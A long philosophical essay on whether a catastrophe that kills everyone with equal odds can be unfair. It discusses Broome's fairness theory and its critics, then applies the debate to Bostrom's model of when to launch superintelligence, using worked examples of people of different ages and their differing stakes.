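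A person might also have reason to care, before anyone dies, whether deaths are correlated. *Resource allocation, equity and public risk* compares a disaster that would kill many people at once with hazards that kill a few each year, when both give a person the same annual probability of death. The person may still prefer one to the other, depending on anxiety and on how they value the present compared with the future. If the prospect of a shared catastrophe makes people more afraid, each of them can object that the fear harms them individually. That harm would matter even to someone indifferent to the total number of deaths.

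Apart from concern about grief, hardship and fear, catastrophe aversion is a judgement that some distributions of deaths are worse than others even though they are worse for nobody. This judgement may give a government a good, though impersonal, reason to act.

### When nobody is left

Extinction also involves losses that smaller catastrophes do not. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early. The main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them.

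We can represent this by adding a further loss, *X*, to the number of deaths if nobody survives. If 800 million people out of eight billion are certain to die, the expected loss is 800 million deaths. If there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, the expected loss is 800 million deaths plus *X*/10, which is worse if *X* is greater than zero. This explains why someone might prefer the certain deaths without being catastrophe-averse in general. The same person could be indifferent between 100 million certain deaths and a one-in-ten chance of a billion, since humanity would survive in either case.

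Part of *X* may be that nobody would be left to compensate the victims or rebuild. After a smaller disaster, those responsible can pay the victims' families, and survivors can restore what they have lost. If everyone dies, the lack of compensation adds no further complaint, because compensation for a death goes to the living and no relatives remain to go without it. But whoever creates the risk can't plan to make amends afterwards.

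Rebuilding is different because people can have a stake in what happens after they die. A parent wants their children to live long lives, and a scientist may want others to continue their research. Extinction would defeat such hopes, which is a loss to the people who hold them. But these are the complaints of people alive now, whose hopes for what will outlast them differ.

### Future generations

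All the people who would have lived if humanity had survived may make up a much larger part of *X*. Some philosophers think that every life worth living is good in itself, and that the combined value of such lives has no upper limit. On their view, the loss of future generations would greatly outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive. It is less clear whether people who never existed would have a complaint.

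Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, discuss this question using Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons can justify rejecting a principle, so the extra happiness the world would contain if future people existed is not enough to justify it.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that failing to create someone cannot wrong them. On her view, to wrong a person is to fail to take their interests into account, and if we don't create a person, nobody bears a burden as a result. She also denies that existence is an interest. A person must exist to have any interests, so not being created can't set anyone's interests back. She does think that extinction can wrong people who already exist, for instance by causing them to die prematurely.

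One reply is that non-existence has the same value for a person as a life that is neither good nor bad. Failing to create a happy person would then leave that person worse off. But almost everything we do affects which people will exist. If all the people we failed to create could object, someone could reasonably reject almost every principle, and ordinary activities would be wrong.

Beard and Kaczmarek prefer a reply that draws on Derek Parfit, who held that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If we fail to create someone who would have had a good life, we haven't made them worse off, but we have failed to do something that would have been good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek think this can give possible people a claim on us, though not necessarily one equivalent to the claims of existing people. They also argue that existence itself doesn't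 have to be an interest. If someone's life would be terrible, it would be in their interest not to be created, so what matters is how good or bad the life would be.

The example of a terrible life helps less than it seems to, because a person we create to suffer will exist and can object to what we did, while a happy person we never create will not exist to object. Parfit's distinction gives us a good reason to count possible benefits when we compare outcomes, but that reason becomes a complaint only if somebody can have a complaint in a world where they never exist. Finneron-Burns denies this, and her position is more plausible because a complaint has to be somebody's own.

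Extinction would not be unfair in Broome's sense even if possible people have claims. If everyone who might have lived has an equal claim to exist, extinction leaves all those claims unmet, while humanity's survival meets only some of them. Any complaint these people had about extinction would therefore be non-comparative.

Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that we have reason to prevent extinction because humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and the right response to something with such value is to sustain it. He agrees with Finneron-Burns that the wrongness of extinction does not lie in a loss to people who never come to exist. Because his reason does not depend on the number of happy lives to come, it could support keeping humanity in existence without implying that we should make the future population as large as possible.

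Frick's view requires some account of what humanity is. *'Humanity'*, a later discussion of his paper, suggests that most people use the word for something closer to a corporate body, independent of its members, than to all living humans. Even if humanity is such a body, it doesn't follow that it has interests or can complain. People who let a language die out do not wrong the language, even if it was worth preserving for its own sake and letting it die was regrettable.

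## Whether equal odds leave anything unfair

The number of deaths and the loss of future generations can make extinction dreadful, but they don't make it unfair to anyone. The case for thinking that equal odds leave nothing unfair is short:

1. A person has a fairness complaint only if somebody with an equal claim had a better chance than they did, or ended up better off.
2. If a catastrophe will kill everyone or no one, and everyone has the same odds, then nobody has a better chance than anybody else and nobody ends up better off.
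3. So nobody has a fairness complaint about such a catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The case as described makes premise 2 true, provided that everyone has an equal claim to life and we compare only the people at risk. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject premise 1. Broome's theory implies premise 1, and Rowe, whose account of unfairness is quite different, also thinks that no one can complain of unfairness in a risky choice without inequality.

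Even if equal odds leave nothing unfair, someone who exposes everybody to a deadly risk may need a better defence than that the risk was equal.

### Whether fairness is only comparative

Hooker rejects premise 1. Suppose he has promised Jack and Jill £50 each, has enough money to pay them both, and burns it. Each gets the same proportion of what he owes them, which is none, so on Broome's theory he has treated them fairly. Hooker agrees that he has treated them fairly in comparison with each other, but he thinks he has still been unfair to both, because he gave neither of them what he owed. He thinks fairness requires us to meet people's claims as fully as we can, as well as in proportion. A preventable catastrophe that kills everyone resembles the burnt money, since all the claimants go without something they could all have had.

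In *The equality of lotteries* (2008), Saunders defended lotteries as a way to respect equal claims. He later criticised Broome for holding that fairness does not itself require us to meet claims, and Wintein and Heilmann list him with Hooker among those who think fairness is partly absolute. If we could easily meet a person's claim but don't, it seems odd to say we have treated them perfectly fairly because we failed everyone else too.

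Hooker also counts rights as part of fairness. He thinks a doctor who takes a patient's liver against the patient's will and gives it to somebody else treats the patient unfairly as well as unjustly. If people have a similar right not to be killed, someone who wrongly kills everyone has been unfair to each of them. Broome would call that unjust but not unfair.

Wintein and Heilmann distinguish between absolute and notional claims. A claim is absolute if its holder should get all of it, whatever claims other people have. For example, Abram has an absolute claim to the 20 that Romeo borrowed from him. A notional claim entitles its holder only to a share, which depends on the other claims. Suppose Anna has worked one day a week on a project and Beta three, and the project is now worth 20. Anna's fair share is 5, and nothing is wrong if she doesn't get the rest. In their theory, fairness requires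 us to meet absolute claims as fully as possible and to meet individual claims in proportion to their strength. If these aims conflict, the absolute claims come first.

A claim not to be killed looks absolute, because it doesn't shrink when more people have one. A claim to a place in a crowded shelter is more like Anna's claim. So on this theory, a preventable extinction is unfair to everyone it kills. The theory also reverses Broome's verdict that rescuing one person out of eight billion would make the outcome less fair. For Wintein and Heilmann, the rescue meets one more absolute claim without taking anything from anyone, so fairness itself supports it.

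Piller answers such critics by distinguishing Broome's satisfaction requirement from fairness. He imagines marking his students' essays by throwing dice. The students could rightly object that he has ignored the published criteria and shown their work no respect. Now suppose he marks one essay properly and gives it a poor mark. That student has an extra complaint, because everyone else had the chance of a lucky throw. We need a word for what is wrong here, and Broome uses "unfair". Piller allows that ordinary speakers might also call the dice unfair to the whole class, but thinks they would be using a second notion of fairness.

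This reply largely succeeds. Everyone in the dispute agrees that Jack and Jill can complain about the burnt money, and would agree that Jack's complaint would be just as good if he were the only creditor. Likewise, the complaint of someone who dies because a government neglected to protect them does not depend on how others were treated. Calling these complaints of unfairness does not make them comparative. Premise 1 is therefore safe if it is about comparative fairness, but false if "fairness" includes giving people what we owe them.

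The choice of words still makes some difference. Broome has to say that fairness gives a reason against rescuing the one person, even though other reasons outweigh it, whereas his critics can deny that there is any such reason on balance. People also use "unfair" loosely to mean morally wrong, which Hooker thinks wastes the word, since "wrong" already has that meaning. Someone who calls extinction unfair in this sense is not disagreeing with Broome.

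Tomlin (2012), in *On Fairness and Claims*, raises a different doubt, about claims themselves. He argues that if fairness is the proportionate satisfaction of claims, it can't tell us which claims people should have or how to share out goods that we owe to nobody. In one of his examples, a father takes his elder daughter to the zoo but not his younger daughter or the neighbour's daughter. Only his younger daughter seems to have a complaint. Tomlin says that to explain the difference, we have to give her a claim that the neighbour's daughter lacks, perhaps to the things her sister gets or to fair treatment. But he argues that Broome's theory leaves no room for a claim to fair treatment, and that it implies that treating people unfairly does not wrong them.

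If Tomlin is right, fairness covers more than Broome's theory allows. But the younger daughter's complaint still depends on her sister's trip. If their father had taken neither of them, she might be disappointed, but she couldn't say that he had favoured her sister. We might have to remove the mention of claims from premise 1, but it would still require an inequality, and there is no inequality in a common fate.

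### Levelling down

Broome's theory implies that it can be fairer for everyone to go without a good than for some people to have it. Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, face a similar problem, the levelling-down objection. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, illustrate it with two siblings, Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who will soon have a serious disability. If Ann developed the same disability through natural causes, the two would be equally badly off. An egalitarian must say that this would be better in one way. According to the objection, it would not be better in any way, so egalitarianism is false.

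Otsuka and Voorhoeve reply that Ann's becoming disabled would be better in one respect, because it would end the unfairness of her being better off than Ben, but they don't think it would be better overall. Equality can't explain why it is better for everyone to be well off than for everyone to be badly off, so egalitarians have to value well-being too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also distinguish inequality from not having enough to survive. The two often occur together, but a starving person is badly off whatever other people have.

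Extinction would be the most extreme form of levelling down. Suppose a disaster is about to kill all but a thousand people. Killing the thousand as well would remove the inequality between them and the dead. Broome can say that this would be much worse overall, but he also has to say that it would be fairer. Many people will think it would not be better in any respect.

However, the levelling-down objection doesn't show that extinction is unfair. If it succeeds, inequality is not bad in itself, and people have fewer complaints of unfairness than Broome thinks. People persuaded by the objection often turn to prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more the worse off a person is in absolute terms. Derek Parfit compared this to altitude. People on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people in the valley, but they would find it just as hard if the valley were empty. In the same way,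 prioritarians think that a person's death matters just as much whether or not anyone survives, and they don't think that survivors would add an unfairness that extinction lacks.

Someone can also accept the argument without thinking that the deaths of the last thousand people would be good in any way. Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, discusses a view on which people have claims to benefits, and a person's claim is stronger if they are worse off than those whose interests conflict with theirs. He argues that a modified version of this view avoids the levelling-down objection. Killing the thousand would benefit nobody, so nobody could have a claim to it. Premise 1 is about when people have fairness complaints, and it doesn't imply that removing everyone they could compare themselves with makes things better.

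### Lotteries when everyone could have the good

When two patients need a kidney, a coin toss between them is fair because the hospital has only one. Saunders says lotteries are fair because the equal chance they give people can act "as a surrogate for their equal claim to the good". He discusses the English city of Brighton and Hove, where a lottery for school places caused an outcry. Parents might come to accept such a lottery if the best school is too small for every child who wants to go there, but they would have no reason to if it had room for them all.

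Suppose the hospital has two kidneys for its two patients. It tosses a coin, and will give each patient a kidney if the coin lands heads but throw both kidneys away if it lands tails. In this case of common fate, the patients have equal chances and neither will end up better off than the other. But an even chance of a kidney is a poor surrogate for a kidney that the hospital could have given them.

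If the hospital has only one kidney, it can tell the patient who loses the coin toss that saving them would have meant letting someone with an equal claim die. If it has two kidneys and still tosses a coin, it cannot say this. It can prove that the coin was fair, but that doesn't answer the patients, who object to the toss itself and never suspected favouritism.

This objection does not refute premise 1. The complaint is not comparative, because a lone patient could object in the same way if the hospital had one kidney and tossed a coin to decide whether to use it. But the two-kidney case does refute the idea that people with equal odds have nothing to object to. If everyone has equal odds, no one can complain of favouritism, but equal odds help to justify a risk only if the decision-maker could not have spared everyone.

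The same contrast appears in two cases at sea. The skipper of a sinking boat has no way to make all four of his passengers safe, but he raises each one's chance of survival from zero to one-half by putting them all into an unreliable lifeboat. In the second case, a captain steers a sound boat out of calm water into a storm that will sink it with probability one-half. His passengers have the same odds as those in the lifeboat, but he has lowered their chances from near certainty. In a footnote on correlated risks, Rowe says that the possibility of everyone faring as badly as possible may be an extra reason against a choice, especially if each person could have fared better under an alternative. Each of the captain's passengers could have fared better if he had stayed in calm water, while the skipper had no alternative that would have been better for each of his.

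A government that tries an untested way to deflect an asteroid is in the skipper's position if the asteroid would otherwise hit. People who create a new risk of extinction are in the captain's position, unless they can show that avoiding the risk would also have led to deaths.

The captain might try to show that. Suppose one of the four passengers has a disease that will kill that passenger before the boat can reach port through calm water. The storm route is quick enough to save them, and this time the storm has only a one-in-ten chance of sinking the boat. The calm route leads to one certain death, and the storm route leads to 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 deaths on average. Neither route is sure to save everyone, so the captain, like the skipper, has to choose between dangers.

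The strength of this defence depends partly on what people know about the disease. If nobody can tell who has it, and each passenger is equally likely to, then each has a one-in-four chance of dying on the calm route and a one-in-ten chance in the storm. The storm is better for every passenger, and the captain can tell each of them so. It may even be fairer in Broome's sense, since the calm route would leave one passenger dead and three alive. If everyone knows that A is the sick passenger, the other three are safe on the calm route, and the captain puts them in danger for A's sake by choosing the storm. He may be right to do so, but he can't defend his choice by pointing out that all four face the same odds in the storm, because their odds on the calm route would have been very different.

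The defence also requires that the captain had no third option, such as waiting a day for the storm to pass. Similar questions arise if powerful AI might cure fatal diseases but might also kill everyone. The defence is weaker if slower development would save most of the same patients at a much lower risk, and it has to account for some people needing the cures much more than others.

### Being better off at someone else's expense

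Rowe thinks inequality alone is not enough for unfairness. He thinks a person has a complaint when someone else is better off at their expense, meaning that the other person's gain is causally tied to their loss. In his example, a treatment will blind one of two children, so neither child can do well unless the other does badly. He would therefore choose a different treatment that gives both children partial sight, even though the risky one has a slightly higher expected value for each of them.

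Frick had defended the risky treatment in a similar case. He suggested that the loser may have no valid complaint, because the children exchange their claim to a sure but smaller benefit for a gamble that is in both their interests. Rowe answers that the loser's complaint is that somebody was bound to benefit from the loser's misfortune, not just that the result was unequal.

He illustrates the difference with a coin toss. A distant benefactor will give Cara £1,000 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. On tails, the future in which she has the money disappears. But if the benefactor instead gives the money to David on tails, David lives the better future that might have been hers. Cara's complaint is weak, since she is no worse off than if nobody had tossed the coin. The blind child has a stronger one, because the other treatment would have given that child partial sight.

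Independent risks don't raise this complaint, even when the results look the same. Suppose 500 children each get a treatment with an independent one-half chance of leaving them blind. About half will go blind, but their blindness isn't what allows the others to see. Rowe concludes that nobody has a complaint of unfairness. Otsuka and Voorhoeve disagree, and would give all the children partial sight to avoid the inequality.

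Rowe thinks the complaint is strongest when the risks are perfectly inversely correlated, as in the one-winner lottery, and weakens as the inverse correlation does. It disappears once the risks are independent, and it doesn't return if they are positively correlated. When everyone will live or die together, nobody's survival depends on anybody else's death. Rowe adds that a shared predicament doesn't damage solidarity, which the philosopher Frances Kamm defines as the "desire for all to get something". Having to hope for one another's bad luck does damage it, but people who share the same fate have no reason to hope for that.

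So Rowe's account supports the conclusion that nobody has a fairness complaint about a perfectly correlated catastrophe. But it also implies that if everyone has an independent one-in-ten risk of death, none of the roughly 800 million victims has a complaint of unfairness. It is hard to believe that this would be no more unfair than a catastrophe with no survivors. We can still agree with Rowe about common fate without accepting his account of independent risks, because when everyone shares the same fate, there is also none of the inequality that others would object to.

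Some people might still gain at others' expense before a catastrophe. Suppose a company's owners live in luxury for ten years on the profits of a technology that then kills everyone. They die with everyone else, but for those ten years they are better off because they put everyone else in danger. Others could complain that the gains from the risk were unequal, and this complaint would be just as strong if the catastrophe never happened.

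### Whether a shared fate is like a gamble within one life

If people who share a fate have no conflicting interests, perhaps we can judge a risk to all of them as we would judge a risk to one person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve contrast two ideas that bear on this comparison, the unity of the individual and the separateness of persons. As Lange defines them, the unity of the individual makes it appropriate to balance a person's possible gains against their own possible losses, for that person's sake, while the separateness of persons makes it inappropriate to balance different people's gains and losses as if they fell within a single life.

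Otsuka and Voorhoeve imagine a parent who has to move to a city or a suburb. A child who develops a certain physical disability would do better in the city, which has specialist care, while a healthy child would do better in the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve compare three versions of the case, in which each child has an even chance of becoming disabled. The numbers are levels of lifetime well-being.

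| Children | City | Suburb | Choice they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 60 if healthy, 39 if disabled | 70 if healthy, 30 if disabled | Suburb |
| Two children, exactly one of whom will be disabled | 60 for one, 39 for the other | 70 for one, 30 for the other | City |
| Two children who will both be healthy or both be disabled | Both 60 or both 39 | Both 70 or both 30 | Suburb |

In every version, each child's expected well-being is ½ × 60 + ½ × 39 = 49.5 in the city and ½ × 70 + ½ × 30 = 50 in the suburb. A parent with only one child who chooses the suburb can say afterwards, even if the child becomes disabled, that it was the best choice for that child given what anyone knew.

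If exactly one of two children will be disabled, the parent could say the same thing to each of them. But the disabled child could answer that choosing the suburb gave 10 more units to a sibling who was already better off and took 9 from the child who was worse off. When the two children share a fate, neither can give this answer, because if they are disabled, both have lost 9 units and no sibling has gained. Otsuka and Voorhoeve therefore think that the parent should choose the suburb, as in the case of one child.

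Prioritarians can resist this even for a single child. If we give extra weight to low levels of well-being by taking the square root of each number before averaging, the city scores about 7.00 and the suburb about 6.92 in all three versions, so the parent should always choose the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that this treats one child's two possible futures as though they belonged to different people. If the prioritarians are right, a shared gamble with a terrible worst outcome is harder to justify than people's expected well-being suggests. But this extra objection comes from how badly off people might be, and it would apply equally to a gamble with one life.

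The comparison with a single life therefore supports the view that a common fate gives nobody a comparative complaint, but it does not excuse every shared risk. The parent can defend the suburb only because 50 is more than 49.5. The captain who steers a sound boat into a storm for no good reason can't tell any of his passengers that he did his best for them. Each has the same complaint that a lone passenger would have, and it is no weaker because the others have it too.

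People who share a fate are still separate people. A possible gain makes up for a risk only if both belong to the same person, so the gamble has to be worth taking for each individual, not just for humanity as a whole. If it were good for one child and bad for the other, the fact that they would live or die together would not entitle the parent to add up the results. The comparison also doesn't settle who may decide, since a person may take risks with their own life that a stranger may not take for them.

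Even with those limits, the comparison could justify large risks. Suppose a technology has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone at once, and will otherwise add ten years to the 40 that each person has left. If well-being were simply years of life, everyone would expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 years instead of 40, and the technology would be in each person's interest. Otsuka and Voorhoeve use a less crude measure, based on which gambles a person would prefer, for their own sake, after calm and informed thought. Many people might refuse a one-in-ten chance of immediate death for ten more years, and the gamble would then be against their interest. But if everyone would accept it for their own sake, neither fairness nor self-interest would give anyone a reason to object to the gamble itself. Those who still thought it wrong to risk extinction would have to appeal to something else, such as the future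 generations who would never live.

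## Equal odds with unequal stakes

The gamble that would add ten years to everyone's life was easy to judge because everyone had 40 years left. In a real population, which includes newborns and people in hospices, people who face identical odds can have very different stakes. A catastrophe that killed everybody would take 80 years from some people and a few days from others, and the technology behind the danger might also help some people far more than others.

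### What a shared risk adds

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone within the next ten years, and that this is independent of other causes of death. For someone with a probability *r* of dying from other causes in that time, the catastrophe changes the outcome only if they would have survived, so it adds 0.1 × (1 − *r*) to their risk. A healthy young adult's ten-year risk might rise by 9.8 percentage points, from 2% to 11.8%, while a very old person's might rise by 4 points, from 60% to 64%.

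The risk of catastrophe also narrows the gap between their chances of surviving the decade, from 98% and 40% to 88.2% and 36%. Someone who cared only about equalising chances of survival would have to count this in its favour, which is a form of levelling down. The young adult's complaint, which doesn't depend on the gap, is that the young face a larger increase in their risk of death and stand to lose more years of life.

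It is a simplification to assume that everyone faces identical odds. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and would kill everyone in cities but only half the people on remote islands. A city dweller then has a 10% chance of dying in it, and an islander has a 5% chance. If it happens, some islanders will outlive everyone else. People could again complain that others had better chances or ended up better off.

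### Bostrom's argument for an early launch

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today could gain from accepting a large risk of it. He compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette. The condition is ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might cure most of what kills them.

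Bostrom's argument considers only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If people have *L*₀ years left on average without it and *L*₁ years if it succeeds, and there is a probability *x* that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

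(1 − *x*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, or *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

Bostrom sets *L*₀ at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. For *L*₁ he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

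Most of the paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but some people will die before it arrives. In Bostrom's basic model, the best moment comes when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are a person's yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. With Bostrom's life expectancies and a danger that shrinks by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. If the danger starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is over nine years.

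### Three people with different amounts to lose

An average of 40 years hides important differences between people. For example, Maya is 20, Omar is 40, and Ruth is 70, and each would live to 80 without a launch. If the launch succeeded, each would live for 60 years from today. If it failed, all three would die immediately.

| Person | Years left without a launch | Break-even risk | Expected change at a 20% risk |
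|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60 | 0% | −12 years |
| Omar | 40 | 33% | +8 years |
| Ruth | 10 | 83% | +38 years |

At a 20% risk, launching gives everyone 0.8 × 60 = 48 expected years. That is 12 fewer than Maya has now, 8 more than Omar has and 38 more than Ruth has. All three face the same odds of catastrophe, but Maya should refuse any risk, while Ruth should accept a risk of up to five in six.

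The disagreement almost disappears if success brings 1,400 years instead of 60. The break-even risks are then about 96% for Maya, 97% for Omar and 99% for Ruth, because the gain is so large that the years each of them has now hardly matter. But this assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom also considers discounting each year by 3% relative to the one before. At that rate, and assuming each person's yearly risk of death is constant (1 in 60 for Maya, 1 in 40 for Omar and 1 in 10 for Ruth), the break-even risks fall to about 34%, 44% and 76%. A 50% risk would then be in Ruth's interest but not in Maya's or Omar's.

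People of the same age can disagree too. If success would extend their lives from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60 = 33% for someone who is already as well off as they would be afterwards. For someone who is poor or in pain, and whose life would also become twice as good, it is 1 − 40/(2 × 60) = 67%.

### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Those who are worse off have less to lose and more to gain, and many won't live until the technology is safer. He adds that giving them priority therefore favours launching sooner. At a 45% risk, for example, the expected changes are −27 years for Maya, −7 for Omar and +23 for Ruth, a total loss of 11 years. If we count Ruth's years double because she has the fewest left, the total becomes a gain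 of 12.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years of life to lose, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Their youth narrows the gap in remaining life expectancy but does not close it.

Whether Ruth is worse off than Maya depends on what we measure.

| Person | Years left: no launch | Years left: success | Years left: failure | Age at death: no launch | Age at death: success | Age at death: failure |
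|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 60 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Omar | 40 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 40 |
| Ruth | 10 | 60 | 0 | 80 | 130 | 70 |

If we count only the years people have left, a launch makes all three equal whether it succeeds or fails. If we count whole lives, they are equal without a launch, and a launch leaves Maya worst off either way.

The argument that equal odds leave nothing unfair assumes that nobody ends up better off than anybody else in a catastrophe that kills everyone, which is true only if we ignore the past. On Broome's theory, whether the catastrophe is unfair to Maya depends on what people have a claim to. If everyone has an equal claim to go on living, the catastrophe leaves all those claims equally unmet. But if the equal claim is to a reasonably long life, Ruth has had most of what she was owed and Maya has had very little, so the catastrophe is unfair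 to Maya even though they die together.

Bostrom rejects the idea that people count as better off simply because they have already lived longer. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at 30. One dose of a drug would let whoever takes it live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to the dose. His example supports counting whole lives, since both would die at 30 without the drug. It therefore gives no reason to ignore that a catastrophe would end Maya's life at 20 and Ruth's at 70.

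He also considers a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that. Launching then looks much worse. Maya has 50 years left before her cup is full, Omar has 30 and Ruth has none. At a 20% risk, Maya loses 10 of those years in expectation and Omar loses 6, while Ruth neither gains nor loses. No one benefits from the launch unless it also makes life better.

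The full cup view has some support as a principle for public spending. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, sees no justification for countries such as the United States spending health-care resources on extending the normal lifespan, although he accepts that most of us want to go on living for a very long time. Bostrom answers that the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

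This is convincing evidence that life after 70 has value for the people living it. But Maya can agree that Ruth would enjoy another 60 years and still object to risking her own chance of reaching 70 to provide them. Bostrom recognises that the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which everyone should have the chance of a normal lifespan, is often a comparative view of this kind. His reply to the full cup view does little to answer the comparative view.

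### Comparing the strongest complaints

Adding up everyone's expected years would let Ruth's gain cancel Maya's loss. Contractualists avoid this by comparing people's complaints one at a time. According to *Summary*, an outline of work by the philosopher Emma Curran, the strength of a person's complaint depends on how much a decision would affect their well-being, discounted by the probability of that effect. Someone who rejects all adding up then chooses the option favoured by the person with the strongest complaint.

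At a 20% risk, Maya's complaint against launching is an expected loss of 12 years. Ruth's complaint against not launching is the 38 expected years she would miss. Ruth's complaint is stronger, so on this view the launch should go ahead. At a risk of about 42%, each stands to lose 25 expected years if the decision goes against them. Above that level, Maya's complaint is stronger and the launch should not go ahead.

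Contractualists are slightly less cautious in this case than people who simply add up benefits, though one might expect the opposite because contractualists won't sacrifice one person for a larger total. At a 40% risk, launching means that Maya loses 24 expected years, Omar loses 4 and Ruth gains 26. The total is a loss of 2 years, which counts against launching, but Ruth's complaint against not launching is still the strongest.

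The number of people on each side makes no difference to this comparison. Suppose there are a thousand people like Maya and only one like Ruth. At a 20% risk the thousand lose 12,000 expected years between them, but no single complaint is as strong as Ruth's. It is hard to accept that they must all run the risk for her. A more moderate view lets us add up weaker complaints if they are strong enough compared with the strongest one. Maya's complaint is about a third as strong as Ruth's, which seems enough to count when both concern years of life.

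Contractualists also can't easily defend Maya by appealing to the future generations who would be lost. Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that longtermism, the view that we have compelling moral reasons to improve the far future, conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up people's claims. Someone who refuses to add up the complaints of a thousand living people needs some other reason to give great weight to the sum of benefits to people who might live later.

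The comparison also changes if we look at what people would actually lose, without discounting it by probability. Maya loses 60 years if the launch fails, while Ruth loses 50 if nobody attempts a launch that would have succeeded, so Maya now has the stronger complaint. But if everyone knew the outcome in advance, the three of them would not disagree. They would all oppose a launch that was going to fail, and nobody would oppose one that was going to succeed, since Omar and Ruth would gain from it and Maya would be no worse off. They are in conflict only because nobody knows the outcome, and Maya has more to lose from attempting a launch that fails, while Ruth has more to lose from forgoing one that would have succeeded.

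### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström strongly opposes rushing towards superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects first that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today, because he also cares about future generations. He also thinks Bostrom should count people's preferences instead of their well-being. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would reject even 1%. He considers it paternalism to launch superintelligence anyway because it would be good for them, and he faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

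Häggström has no survey to support his guess about what people would accept. But Bostrom himself says that few people would take a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He also includes models in which extra years matter less the more of them a person has, and he points out that people's stated preferences can differ from their interests, for example because they misjudge the risks or love other people.

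Bostrom answered similar objections on the online forum LessWrong, where he also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and studied it because it might be one part of a more plausible view. Häggström suspects that this modesty lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion whenever someone challenges it. Bostrom also accepted that concern for children favours a later launch, but said concern for parents favours an earlier one. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as support for speeding up AI, Bostrom conceded that this was "plausible".

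But concern for relatives doesn't simply cancel out. Suppose Ruth is Maya's grandmother, and each cares about the other's years half as much as her own. At a 20% risk, Ruth's gain of 38 falls to 38 − ½ × 12 = 32, while Maya's loss of 12 becomes a gain of −12 + ½ × 38 = 7. Maya now has a reason to want the launch, although it would still shorten her own life expectancy. Someone who launched for that reason without asking her would be treating her love for her grandmother as consent.

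*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that people who are not purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children. That hedge fails if the children die too. When Ruth's heart fails, Maya will still be alive, and Ruth may care more about that than about living another 60 years.

Another LessWrong reader tested how far Bostrom's results depend on pure self-interest. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is eight months away and gives them an average life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, the launch could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk from about 19% to about 6%.

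This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the eight months as advice, but the delay, though a small sacrifice for existing people on average, would be a very large one for the old. With the constant yearly risks of death used above, Maya has an 83% chance of living another 11 years and Ruth has a 33% chance. Most people in Ruth's position would lose everything the launch could have given them.

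Bostrom remarks that if a launch might kill only some people, we could treat the risk as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A reader objected that the simple model then can't distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the killing monstrous. The reader argued that the chance of extinction is even worse if we care even slightly about future generations, because 3% of humanity could rebuild.

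Bostrom answered that the 97% threshold concerns only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that choosing the victims by lot would give everyone equal chances but very unequal outcomes. He is right about the outcomes, and Broome and Fleurbaey prefer common fate to the one-winner lottery for the same reason. But this shows only that the gamble with everyone's life is fairer than the mass killing, and both could still be monstrous. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance also does little to justify the actions of the people who would launch the system, since they would be doing something that might kill everyone.

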